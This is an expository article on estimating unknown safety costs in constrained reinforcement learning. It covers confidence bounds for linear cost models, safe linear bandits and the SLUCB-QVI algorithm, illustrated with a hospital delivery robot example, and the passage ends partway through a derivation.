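# Estimating safety cost functions from limited data in constrained reinforcement learning

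## What is a safety cost, and why does it have to be estimated?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a control program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning also assigns each action a numerical safety cost and sets a limit on it. Most methods take the cost as given, but in many applications nobody can write the cost function down, so someone has to estimate it from a modest number of measurements, human judgements or past records.

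At each step, a hospital delivery robot is in some state $s$ (its position and speed, and where people are standing) and takes an action $a$. Its policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The transition dynamics $P(s'\mid s,a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward $r(s,a)$ measures progress on the task, here deliveries. The safety cost $c(s,a)$ measures how unsafe action $a$ is in state $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1, based for instance on how closely the robot passes a patient. An episode is one run of $H$ steps.

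In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), an agent maximises reward while keeping one or more costs below a limit. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gives a unified treatment of this setting. It covers problems where a single controller has several objectives, such as delay, loss and throughput. The controller optimises one objective subject to inequality constraints on the others.

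Subtracting a penalty for cost from the reward does not fully replace a constraint, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains. Suppose a shortcut through a ward costs 2 per episode, a detour costs 0, and the average cost may not exceed 1. If the shortcut yields more reward, the best permitted policy takes it in half of all episodes. No penalty weight makes that policy the unique optimum. Below a certain weight, always taking the shortcut scores best, above it, always taking the detour does, and at exactly that weight every mixture scores the same. The best permitted policy also has an average cost exactly at the limit, which leaves no margin for a mistake about the cost.

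### Limits per step and limits in total

A per-step constraint applies to every single action:

$$c(s_t,a_t)\le\tau \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives examples: a maximum dose each time a patient receives a drug, a torque limit on a robot, a minimum distance to an obstacle. A cumulative constraint applies to the expected total over an episode:

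$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b.$$

(Many papers also discount later costs, which changes nothing important here.)

A policy can meet either constraint and break the other. Suppose the hospital robot's episode has three steps, with a per-step limit of $\tau=0.5$ and a cumulative limit of $b=1.0$. A policy with costs 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 stays within the per-step limit, but its total of 1.2 exceeds the cumulative limit. A policy with costs 0.8, 0.1 and 0 has a total of 0.9, which is within the cumulative limit, but it breaks the per-step limit on its first step. Because the cumulative constraint applies to the expected total, it also allows a policy that incurs the maximum cost of 3 in one episode out of four and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.75.

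The two constraints are still closely related. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows how to turn a limit on an episode's total cost into a limit on each step, where the step's cost may not exceed the remaining budget. Under the first policy above, the remaining budget falls from 1.0 to 0.6 to 0.2, so the third step's cost of 0.4 exceeds it. The argument assumes that costs are never negative, since a later negative cost could bring the total back under the limit. To apply the per-step limit during an episode, the agent also has to know the cost it has accumulated so far, so if the cost is estimated, the remaining budget is too.

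### The cost and the dynamics are separate unknowns

An agent may know where its actions lead without knowing how unsafe they are, or the reverse. Both gaps distort a prediction of total cost, and each one's contribution to the error can be calculated exactly.

Write $\nu^\pi(s,a)$ for the expected number of times per episode that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. These visit counts depend on the policy, the starting state and the dynamics, and not on the cost. The total cost is then a weighted sum, an identity that *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* derives in discounted form:

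$$J_c(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\nu^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Now put in an estimated cost $\hat c$, and visit counts $\hat\nu^\pi$ computed from estimated dynamics. Adding and subtracting the term $\sum\nu^\pi\hat c$ gives

$$\hat J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi)=\underbrace{\sum_{s,a}\nu^\pi(s,a)\big(\hat c(s,a)-c(s,a)\big)}_{\text{from the cost}}+\underbrace{\sum_{s,a}\big(\hat\nu^\pi(s,a)-\nu^\pi(s,a)\big)\hat c(s,a)}_{\text{from the dynamics}}.$$

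An error in the estimated cost of a state-action pair matters in proportion to how often the policy visits that pair under the true dynamics. Errors in the estimated dynamics predict that the agent will end up in the wrong states, and their effect is proportional to the estimated cost of those states.

Suppose that in three steps the robot crosses a crowded stretch of corridor once on average, at a cost of 0.9, and empty stretches twice, at a cost of 0.1 each. The true total is 1.1, over the limit of 1.0. The estimated cost of the crowded stretch is only 0.6, and the estimated dynamics give 0.5 visits to it and 2.5 to empty stretches, so the predicted total is 0.55. Of the shortfall of 0.55, the cost estimate accounts for 0.30 and the dynamics for 0.25. Correcting the cost alone raises the prediction to 0.70, and correcting the dynamics alone raises it to 0.80. Both are still under the limit,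 so the violation shows only when both estimates are corrected.

It matters whether a theorem assumes that the cost or the dynamics are unknown. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, assume an unknown safety function and deterministic transitions, and their algorithm uses the transition function directly. The main analysis in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) assumes known reward and cost but unknown dynamics, and an appendix extends it to a learned cost.

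The form of the constraint also determines how much the dynamics matter. To check a per-step limit for its current action, the agent needs only the cost of one state-action pair, while checking a cumulative limit always requires a forecast. This may be part of why the surveys disagree about difficulty. Wachi and colleagues call per-step constraints easier to handle, in theory and in practice, while *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* rates them as significantly harder because they must hold at every step regardless of random outcomes. Even when the agent knows where each action leads, a per-step limit can require looking ahead, because a safe state may be surrounded by unsafe ones. Wachi and Sui therefore let the agent enter a state only if a safe way back exists, and checking this requires the dynamics.

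### What an estimate has to go on

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes explicit constraints, which have a formula that a computer can check, from implicit ones, where the system is too complex for an accurate formula and one has to learn a function that checks state-action pairs. A torque limit is an explicit constraint, while safe driving is the usual example of an implicit one. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) point out in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* that travel time makes an easy reward, but a cost that covers aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes has to account for every other vehicle and pedestrian, and depends partly on personal judgement. Even if a designer managed to write such a function, it might take too much computation to evaluate in a detailed simulator.

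The most direct evidence of a safety cost is a noisy reading, which equals the true cost of one state-action pair plus measurement error. Such readings are scarce when the agent has to go somewhere to take them. Wachi and Sui give the example of a Mars rover, which has no high-resolution images of its surroundings at launch. After it lands, it takes close-up pictures and collects terrain data, and ground operators then judge which positions are safe.

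People can also watch the agent and label a step, a segment or a whole episode as safe or unsafe. Labelling a drive moment by moment takes a lot of the evaluator's limited time, while labelling it as a whole is faster but less precise. In the scheme of Chirra and colleagues, a segment counts as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state, so an "unsafe" label on a hundred-step segment doesn't identify which steps were unsafe.

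Comparisons are easier for the evaluator, who sees two episodes and picks the safer one. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn costs from such preferences. They note that the usual procedure needs annotators throughout training, because the policy keeps producing new behaviour to compare. A comparison also carries little information. If an evaluator prefers one lane change to another, both may be safe or both unsafe, so Li and colleagues also collect safety labels to determine where the limit lies.

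Safe demonstrations are recordings of an expert who respects the constraint without stating it. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) studies the case where the learner sees the expert's rewards but not the costs. Experts are expensive, and sometimes no suitable demonstration exists. Chirra and colleagues mention robot manipulation, where the human's body differs too much from the robot's for the human to demonstrate the task.

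The last source is logs, a fixed set of data from past operation. Learning from logs poses no risk during training because the agent does not interact with the real system, and Wachi and colleagues consider it promising where enough data exist. But even a very large log may contain little data near the limit of what is safe. Hospital dosing records, for example, may have millions of entries but very few doses near the dangerous level, because doctors avoid them. An estimate of where the danger begins then depends on those few doses.

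### Too high and too low

If the estimated cost is too high, the agent avoids safe actions and loses reward, and if it is too low, the agent takes actions that break the limit. Li and colleagues trained agents on simulated navigation tasks, once with the true cost and then with costs learned by several methods, and measured the true cost of the resulting policies over five random seeds. They interpret the results as showing that an earlier method by Chirra and colleagues probably overestimates the cost in these tasks, and that a standard preference model underestimates it.

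| Cost used in training | Goal task: return | Goal task: true cost (limit 20) | Button task: return | Button task: true cost (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 23.50 | 20.70 | 8.96 | 38.25 |
| Learned, too high | 5.78 | 8.20 | −2.01 | 4.26 |
| Learned, too low | 24.26 | 26.97 | 9.01 | 50.78 |

In the Goal task, the agent trained with the overestimate lost three quarters of the return. The one trained with the underestimate gained about 3% in return and exceeded the limit by 35%. The two learning methods differ in more than the direction of their errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that direction. The harm also varies by task. On a walking task in the same study, the preference model stayed just within its limit. Every one of these agents settled on a policy that satisfied the constraint it had been given, so the agents with low estimates had no sign of a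 problem.

Optimisation makes underestimates of safety cost more harmful than their average size suggests. An agent that seeks reward under an estimated constraint is drawn to state-action pairs whose cost is underestimated, because they seem to offer reward without a safety cost. If the agent can observe the true cost when it visits such a pair, it can correct the estimate, but only by committing a violation. It avoids pairs whose cost it overestimates, so those errors can last indefinitely.

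If one has to err, then, it should be upwards, and by a controlled amount. The usual way to do this is an upper cost bound,

$$\bar c(s,a)=\hat c(s,a)+w(s,a),$$

where the margin $w(s,a)$ is wide enough that the true cost exceeds $\bar c(s,a)$ only with some small probability chosen in advance. This guarantee has to cover all pairs at once. Otherwise an optimiser that searches thousands of them will find the few whose bounds happen to be too low. The certified safe set contains the actions with $\bar c(s,a)\le\tau$, and the agent chooses only among these. Wachi and Sui do the same with the signs turned round: their safety function is higher where the state is safer, and they certify a state when a lower bound on its safety clears a threshold.

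Suppose the limit is 0.5 and two actions both have an estimated cost of 0.3. The agent has tried the first action often, so the margin on its estimate is 0.1. It has hardly tried the second, so that margin is 0.3. The agent is allowed to take the first action, because 0.3 + 0.1 is below the limit, but not the second, because 0.3 + 0.3 is above it, even though the two may be equally safe. If the margins are valid, scarce data therefore leads to lost reward rather than violations.

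Under a cumulative constraint, the agent certifies whole policies, and the safety margin has to cover uncertainty in both the cost and the dynamics. The extension in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* therefore tracks the two uncertainties separately and plans with a pessimistic version of the learned cost. This is feasible only if some policy keeps its cost well below the limit $b$, by a distance called the Slater margin. Caution alone is useless because, as Wachi and Sui remark, the safest thing a rover can do is often to stay where it is.

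### One reading, one pair

All of this assumes that the margins shrink as data come in. For a state-action pair that the agent has tried many times, averaging the readings is enough to shrink the margin. For a pair it has never tried, the margin can shrink only if readings from other pairs give information about its cost. The definition of a CMDP doesn't guarantee this, because it allows the cost function to assign an unrelated number to every pair.

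Suppose the cost can vary arbitrarily from one state-action pair to another, and take two hospitals that are identical except at one pair the robot has not tried, where the cost is 0 in the first hospital and 1 in the second. Every reading so far is equally likely in both, so any method will choose the untried action with the same probability $p$ in both. It therefore breaks a per-step limit of 0.5 with probability $p$ in the second hospital and passes up a safe action with probability $1-p$ in the first. More data from other pairs does not help. To be safe in both hospitals, the robot must never try the action, so it never gets the reading that would distinguish them. The certified safe set stays limited to the pairs the robot knew to be safe before it started.

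A cumulative limit is less strict, since the agent can get a few unsafe readings as long as the average stays within the limit. But it still has to learn the cost of each state-action pair separately. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10,000 pairs. If readings fall between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average strays from the true mean), 185 readings per pair are enough to estimate each mean within 0.1 at 95% confidence. That comes to 1.85 million readings for the whole table, and being 95% confident about all pairs at once would require more. The problem is even harder for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously, because it will hardly ever meet the same pair twice.

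Wachi and Sui note that if the safety function has no regularity, the agent cannot infer which decisions are safe. They therefore assume that the function is smooth, so neighbouring states have similar safety values and a reading at one patch of terrain limits how dangerous the next patch can be. Another option is the linear cost model, in which the cost is a weighted sum of known features. All state-action pairs share the same weights, so every reading helps to estimate them. Other methods relate the costs of different pairs in other ways, but every method has to assume some relationship.

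## How does a linear cost model show which actions are safe?

In symbols, the linear cost model is

$$c(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\gamma\rangle=\phi_1(s,a)\,\gamma_1+\dots+\phi_d(s,a)\,\gamma_d .$$

A designer chooses the feature map $\phi$ in advance, so the weight vector $\gamma$ is the only unknown. For the hospital robot, $\phi$ might have two entries between 0 and 1, speed and closeness to the nearest person. Suppose their weights are 0.4 and 0.6. Driving at half speed along an empty corridor has features (0.5, 0) and costs 0.2. Standing still at a medium distance from a patient has features (0, 0.5) and costs 0.3. Driving at half speed past that patient has features (0.5, 0.5), so we can calculate that it costs 0.5 without the robot ever doing it.

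The model can also represent speed that is dangerous only near people if the designer adds speed times closeness as a feature, because the cost only has to be linear in the weights. But then the readings in the empty corridor and next to the patient no longer determine the cost of driving past him, since the new feature is zero in both. The choice of features therefore determines what the agent can infer, and every guarantee for this model holds only if some weight vector reproduces the true cost exactly.

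### From noisy readings to weights

Suppose the agent has taken $n$ readings. Reading $i$ is $z_i=\langle\phi_i,\gamma\rangle+\varepsilon_i$, where $\phi_i$ is the feature vector of the measured pair and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Each reading depends only on the pair at which the agent takes it, so the dynamics don't matter here.

Ordinary least squares picks the weights that minimise the squared differences between predicted and observed costs. With few readings, many weight vectors may fit equally well. Ridge regression settles the choice by adding a small penalty on large weights, with $\lambda>0$:

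$$\hat\gamma=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_i-\langle\phi_i,g\rangle\big)^2+\lambda\|g\|^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat\gamma=A^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i\phi_i,\qquad A=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}.$$

The matrix $A$ depends on where the agent took its readings, not on the values it measured. Each reading makes $A$ larger in the direction of its feature vector and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged.

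To see how wrong the estimated cost of some pair with features $\phi$ can be, substitute $z_i=\langle\phi_i,\gamma\rangle+\varepsilon_i$ into the formula for $\hat\gamma$. After cancelling,

$$\langle\phi,\hat\gamma\rangle-\langle\phi,\gamma\rangle=\Big\langle\phi,\;A^{-1}\Big(\sum_{i}\varepsilon_i\phi_i-\lambda\gamma\Big)\Big\rangle .$$

The sum is the accumulated noise, and $\lambda\gamma$ is the distortion from the penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero. Write $\|x\|_{A^{-1}}=\sqrt{x^{\top}A^{-1}x}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the size of the error by

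$$\|\phi\|_{A^{-1}}\Big(\Big\|\sum_i\varepsilon_i\phi_i\Big\|_{A^{-1}}+\sqrt\lambda\,\|\gamma\|\Big).$$

The part in large brackets is the same for every pair. If a number $\beta$ exceeds it with high probability, the upper cost bound is

$$\bar c(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\hat\gamma\rangle+\beta\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{A^{-1}} .$$

The margin is small in directions the agent has already measured, because $A$ is large there and its inverse is small. With $n$ readings in one direction, the factor $\|\phi\|_{A^{-1}}$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. In a direction without readings, $A$ is still only $\lambda$, so the margin stays large no matter how much data the agent has collected elsewhere. An untried action can still have a small margin if its features combine directions the agent has measured well.

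### How large β has to be

The noise sum is hard to bound because the agent chooses where to measure next on the basis of what it has measured so far, so its readings aren't an independent sample. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, proved that the following value is large enough:

$$\beta=R\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(A)^{1/2}}{\delta\,\det(\lambda I)^{1/2}}}+\sqrt\lambda\,S .$$

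Here $R$ is the noise level, $S$ is a known upper limit on $\|\gamma\|$, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The noise must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. The ratio of determinants measures how much the data have enlarged $A$ overall. $\beta$ depends on the logarithm of this ratio, so it grows very slowly.

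*Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) gives the proof. For any fixed direction, the exponential of the noise sum in that direction, corrected for its variance, has a mean of at most 1 however the agent chooses its readings. Averaging this exponential over all directions, weighted by a normal distribution, keeps the mean at or below 1 and produces the determinants. A non-negative quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, and solving for the noise sum gives the formula. Applying the same argument at the first moment when the bound fails extends it to all times.

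So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights lie in the confidence ellipsoid

$$\mathcal C=\{g:\ \|g-\hat\gamma\|_A\le\beta\}$$

after every reading, where $\|x\|_A=\sqrt{x^\top A x}$. The upper cost bound is the highest cost that any weight vector in this ellipsoid assigns to the pair. If the true weights are inside, the upper bounds hold for all pairs at once, including pairs the agent has never encountered. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues remark that several earlier papers made a mistake here, because they overlooked that later choices depend on earlier readings.

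### An action the robot has never tried

In this example, the two features are speed and closeness, with $\lambda=0.01$, noise $R=0.1$, $\|\gamma\|\le1$, $\delta=0.05$ and a per-step limit of $\tau=0.6$. The robot has taken 100 readings at (0.5, 0) and 16 at (0, 0.5), and its estimate of $\gamma$ is $\hat\gamma=(0.4,0.6)$. It has never driven past a patient, so it has no reading at (0.5, 0.5).

The robot could take these readings safely without knowing the weights. Since $\|\gamma\|\le1$, an action's cost cannot exceed the length of its feature vector. This length is 0.5 for both measured actions, which is below the limit, but 0.71 for (0.5, 0.5), so the bound does not guarantee that action is safe. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) uses this argument to find actions that are safe to explore from the start.

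Each reading at (0.5, 0) adds 0.25 to the speed entry of $A$, and each reading at (0, 0.5) adds 0.25 to the closeness entry. This gives

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}25.01&0\\0&4.01\end{pmatrix},\qquad \beta=0.1\sqrt{2\log\frac{10.01}{0.05\times0.01}}+0.1\approx0.545 .$$

For the untried action, the estimated cost is $0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.6=0.5$. Its margin is

$$0.545\times\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{25.01}+\frac{0.25}{4.01}}\approx0.545\times0.269\approx0.147,$$

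so the upper bound is about 0.647. This exceeds 0.6, and the robot may not take the action, even though its best guess is that the action is safe.

Almost all of the margin comes from uncertainty about the closeness weight. The weight vector in the ellipsoid that gives the action its highest predicted cost is about (0.44, 0.85). Its speed weight is close to the estimate, but its closeness weight is far from it. More readings in the empty corridor therefore can't lower the upper bound enough, since even an unlimited number would leave it above 0.63. But 29 more readings at (0, 0.5) would bring it just below 0.6 if the estimate stayed the same.

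| Action | Estimated cost | Upper bound after 116 readings | Upper bound after 29 more at (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half speed, empty corridor (0.5, 0) | 0.20 | 0.254 | 0.256 |
| Standing near a patient (0, 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.436 | 0.383 |
| Half speed past a patient (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.647 | 0.600 (0.5999) |

The bound for the empty corridor rises slightly, because the new readings increase $\beta$ without measuring speed. In practice, the new readings would also change the estimate. If the closeness weight turned out to be higher than 0.6, the robot would need more readings to certify the action, or would correctly never certify it.

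The robot is not allowed to measure at (0.5, 0.5) until it has certified that action, so it has to learn about it from safer actions. Measuring there directly would be quicker, since 17 readings would have the same effect as the 29 near a standing patient.

The size of $\beta$ greatly affects the margin. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues restate a 2008 bound by Dani and colleagues that would give a $\beta$ of about 12 in this example, instead of 0.545. The margin on the untried action would then be about 3.3, on a cost that can't exceed 1. A tighter inequality can therefore reduce the data an agent needs without any change to its sensors. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) and *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (2026) continue research on this family of inequalities.

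### What determines the amount of data

To certify an action, the agent needs a margin smaller than the distance between the estimated cost and the limit. The margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readings, so an estimated cost half as far from the limit requires about four times as many readings. Suppose the robot divides its readings equally between speed and closeness. To certify (0.5, 0.5) at an estimated cost of 0.5, it needs 62 readings of each, or 124 in total. (That is fewer than the 145 in the example, where most of the readings went to speed.) At an estimated cost of 0.55, it would need 276 of each, or 552 in total. The factor is slightly more than four because $\beta$ also grows.

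The number of features matters in two ways. The agent has to spread its readings over $d$ directions, and $\beta^2$ also grows about in proportion to $d$. The second effect is easiest to see in the simpler and slightly larger version of $\beta$ that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give for feature vectors no longer than $L$:

$$\beta=R\sqrt{d\log\frac{1+nL^2/\lambda}{\delta}}+\sqrt\lambda\,S .$$

Amani and colleagues prove a result of this form. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the limit and the cost of the best safe action. Their agent explores at random among actions that are safe for any admissible weights. It is then very likely to have certified the best safe action after a number of rounds proportional to

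$$\frac{\beta^2}{\lambda_-\,\Delta^2},$$

where $\lambda_-$ measures how well the exploratory actions cover the least explored direction. In the sampling scheme they suggest, $\lambda_-$ is proportional to $1/d$. Up to logarithms, the number of rounds therefore grows with $d^2/\Delta^2$. If the best action lies exactly at the limit, $\Delta$ is zero, and no finite amount of exploration guarantees that the agent will certify it.

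The number of state-action pairs doesn't appear in any of these formulas. A robot with 10,000 pairs and one whose speed varies continuously need the same amount of data if they have the same features, noise and distance to the limit. The linear model needs less data only because it assumes a few features suffice. If the designer gives every pair its own feature, equal to 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere, the model can represent any cost function. But $d$ then equals the number of pairs, $A$ only counts the visits to each one, and a reading at one pair again gives no information about the cost of another.

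### From actions to policies

The same weights also give the total cost of a policy. Because $\gamma$ is the same at every step, it can come out of the sum and the expectation:

$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\langle\phi(s_t,a_t),\gamma\rangle\Big]=\langle\Phi^\pi,\gamma\rangle,\qquad \Phi^\pi=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The vector $\Phi^\pi$ holds the policy's expected total of each feature per episode, here speed and closeness. It is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the visit count times the features. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) uses the one-step version, where the expected cost of a randomised choice is the dot product of the weights and the choice's expected features.

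If the dynamics are known, the upper bound for a cumulative constraint has the same form as the one for a single action:

$$\bar J_c(\pi)=\langle\Phi^\pi,\hat\gamma\rangle+\beta\,\|\Phi^\pi\|_{A^{-1}} .$$

After its 116 readings, the robot evaluates a policy that drives along an empty corridor for two steps and then stands near a patient for one. The policy's feature totals are (1.0, 0.5), its estimated total cost is 0.7, and its upper bound is about 0.874, so the robot can certify it under a cumulative limit of $b=0.9$. Adding up the upper bounds for the three steps would give 0.945 and rule the policy out. That sum is too pessimistic because it uses one worst-case weight vector in the corridor and a different one near the patient, although the true weights are the same in both places.

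The bound only covers uncertainty about the cost. If the dynamics model is wrong, the feature totals will be wrong too. Suppose the corridor is busier than the robot's model predicts, and the robot spends one step driving and two standing near patients. The true totals are (0.5, 1.0), for which the upper bound is 1.08, so the robot would have certified a policy that it should have rejected. When the dynamics are unknown, the bound also needs a margin for error in $\Phi^\pi$.

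### Safe linear bandits

Much of the theory comes from linear bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and observes a noisy result that is linear in the action's features. Choices do not affect later states, so there are no dynamics to learn. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used their ellipsoid to make optimistic choices about rewards. The agent picks the action with the highest reward that any plausible weight vector allows. A safe linear bandit adds an unknown constraint, and the agent has to be pessimistic about it.

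Amani and colleagues published one of the earliest of these methods, Safe-LUCB, though *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) credits Moradipari and colleagues with starting this line of work. The agent first explores at random among the actions that are safe from the outset, then uses the ellipsoid to build a certified safe set and picks optimistically within it. Unlike the robot, the agent never observes the safety cost. It observes only a loss that it wants to minimise, but the constraint depends on the same unknown weights through a known matrix, so every reading of the loss is also evidence about safety. The hospital robot couldn't rely on this, since the time a delivery takes does not reveal how dangerous it is.

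Caution can increase regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best safe action. In an ordinary linear bandit, an optimistic agent's regret grows about as $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, so the average loss per round tends to zero. In the safe version, the best action may lie outside the certified safe set for a long time, and the agent can't take it until it is certified, however high its reward might be. Amani and colleagues show that their agent still achieves the $\sqrt T$ rate if $\Delta$ is positive and the agent knows it, because it can then explore for long enough to certify the best action. Otherwise, their guarantee weakens to $T^{2/3}$. They also propose a variant that estimates $\Delta$ as it runs. This variant did better in their simulations when $\Delta$ was positive, but they don't analyze its regret separately.

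Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) study a setting closer to the robot's problem. Each action returns a noisy reward and a noisy cost, each with its own unknown weights, and the agent is given one safe action and its cost $c_0$. The limit applies to the expected cost of a randomised choice, so the agent may sometimes take an action above the limit if it takes lower-cost actions often enough to keep the average within it.

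If the agent knows $c_0$, it has no uncertainty in the direction of the safe action and only has to estimate the part of the weight vector perpendicular to it. If the hospital robot knew that driving along the empty corridor has a cost of 0.2, its upper bound for driving past a patient would fall from 0.647 to about 0.611, which is still slightly too high to show that the action is safe.

To make up for the actions it excludes out of caution, the agent is more optimistic about rewards. It multiplies the reward margin by $(2+\tau-c_0)/(\tau-c_0)$, which is 6 if the cost of the known safe action is 0.4 below the limit and 21 if it is 0.1 below. The larger margin leads the agent to take partial steps from the safe action towards the best one and learn from them. The regret is then of order $d\sqrt T/(\tau-c_0)$, ignoring logarithms. Learning is slow when the safe action is close to the limit,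 because the agent has little room to explore.

### Additions since 2024

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, moved from the expected cost of a randomised choice to a limit that every chosen action must respect with high probability. This is the per-step constraint in a one-step problem. Their regret bound is of order

$$\Big(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\Big)\,d\sqrt T,$$

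where $r_0$ is the reward of the known safe action on a scale from 0 to 1. The new numerator means that a safe action near the limit does less harm if it already earns a high reward, since the agent then loses little by falling back on it. The authors also extend the method to several constraints at once. They warn that high-probability constraints often make an agent overly conservative, which is why they keep the version in expectation as an alternative.

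*Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024) extends the problem to online convex optimisation and suggests Markov decision processes with unknown constraints as a next step. *The Safety-Privacy Tradeoff in Linear Bandits* (2025) analyses how far uncertainty shrinks the set of actions the agent can use, and bounds the distance from the best safe outcome to that smaller set. Regret therefore depends on the shape of the safe set as well as the width of the margins.

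For sequential problems, *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) starts with a linear bandit with an unknown constraint, then moves to CMDPs where every episode must satisfy a cumulative constraint. It assumes the agent already has a policy strictly within the limit.

Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, had already extended the per-step version to problems with unknown dynamics, using an algorithm called SLUCB-QVI. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, reported an error in the algorithm's regret proof and gave a corrected argument. The original proof used a result for agents with a fixed set of actions, but a safe agent's set changes with its data, and a small change in the set can greatly change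 the agent's estimate of future reward. The upper cost bound, which keeps the agent within the limit, does not depend on the faulty step. The corrected work uses the same kind of bound, applied to the difference between an action's features and those of the known safe action.

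## What must the agent know in advance to learn the cost without breaking the limit?

An agent shrinks its margins by taking readings, but it may only take readings at actions it has already certified as safe. It therefore needs some prior knowledge to certify its first action. For the hospital robot, a bound on the length of the weight vector was enough. Most work on sequential problems assumes instead that the agent already knows a safe action for every state.

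Amani and colleagues designed their 2021 algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, for a per-step constraint. They assume that the cost, reward and dynamics are unknown but all linear in the same known features $\phi(s,a)$. The reward and cost each have their own weight vector, and the probability of moving to a state $s'$ is the inner product of $\phi(s,a)$ with an unknown vector specific to $s'$. Researchers call this a linear MDP.

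### One episode of SLUCB-QVI

In every state $s$, the agent knows a safe action $a_0(s)$ and its exact cost $c_0(s)$, which is strictly below the limit $\tau$. The difference $\tau-c_0(s)$ is the safety gap. In practice, the known action could be what a company already does, which is safe but earns little.

As in the bandit method of Pacchiano and colleagues, the agent uses this known cost to leave one direction out of the estimation. Write $\phi_0$ for the features of the known safe action, and split the features of any other action into a multiple of $\phi_0$ and a perpendicular remainder, $\phi=\rho\,\phi_0+\phi_\perp$. Then

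$$c(s,a)=\rho\,c_0(s)+\langle\phi_\perp,\gamma\rangle .$$

The agent knows the first term, so it subtracts that term from each reading and fits a ridge regression to what is left. The safe action differs from state to state, so the agent repeats the split and the regression for every state, using all its readings each time. The upper cost bound is

$$\bar c(s,a)=\rho\,c_0(s)+\langle\phi_\perp,\hat\gamma_\perp\rangle+\beta\,\|\phi_\perp\|_{A_\perp^{-1}},$$

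where $A_\perp$ counts only the perpendicular parts of the readings. For the robot driving past a patient, the bound of 0.611 splits into 0.2 (known from the corridor), 0.3 (estimated) and 0.111 (margin). The known safe action has no perpendicular part, so its bound is exactly $c_0(s)$ and the certified safe set is never empty.

The agent must also account for the dynamics to choose the best certified action. Working backwards from the last step, it estimates how much reward it can still collect after each action. In a linear MDP this quantity is linear in the features, so a second ridge regression can estimate it. The regression target is the observed reward plus the highest estimate among the certified actions in the next state. A mistake about the dynamics can lead the agent to choose a poor action, but it cannot add an unsafe action to the certified set.

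Finally, the agent adds a bonus of $\kappa\beta\|\phi\|_{A^{-1}}$ to the value estimate, caps the result at $H$ (the largest total reward an episode can yield when each reward is between 0 and 1), and takes the certified action with the highest value. SLUCB-QVI builds on LSVI-UCB, an unconstrained algorithm by Jin and colleagues that uses the same kind of bonus with $\kappa=1$.

### A small safety gap needs a large bonus

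As in the safe bandit, the agent needs extra optimism about rewards to make up for good actions it hasn't yet certified as safe. Its highest estimate among the certified actions must be at least the value of the best safe action, and the factor $\kappa$ ensures this.

Let $G$ be the safety gap, $V\le H$ the value of the best safe action, and $m$ the margin on that action's cost. Its true cost is at most $\tau$. The estimate can be too high by $m$ and the bound adds another $m$, so the upper cost bound is at most $\tau+2m$. Now suppose the agent goes only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the known safe action to the best one. The upper bound rises in proportion to $\alpha$, so the agent can certify the partial step at

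$$\alpha=\frac{G}{G+2m}.$$

This step is worth at least $\alpha V$, because rewards are never negative. Its bonus exceeds the ordinary error margin by at least $(\kappa-1)\alpha m$. The agent therefore stays optimistic if

$$\alpha\big(V+(\kappa-1)m\big)\ge V .$$

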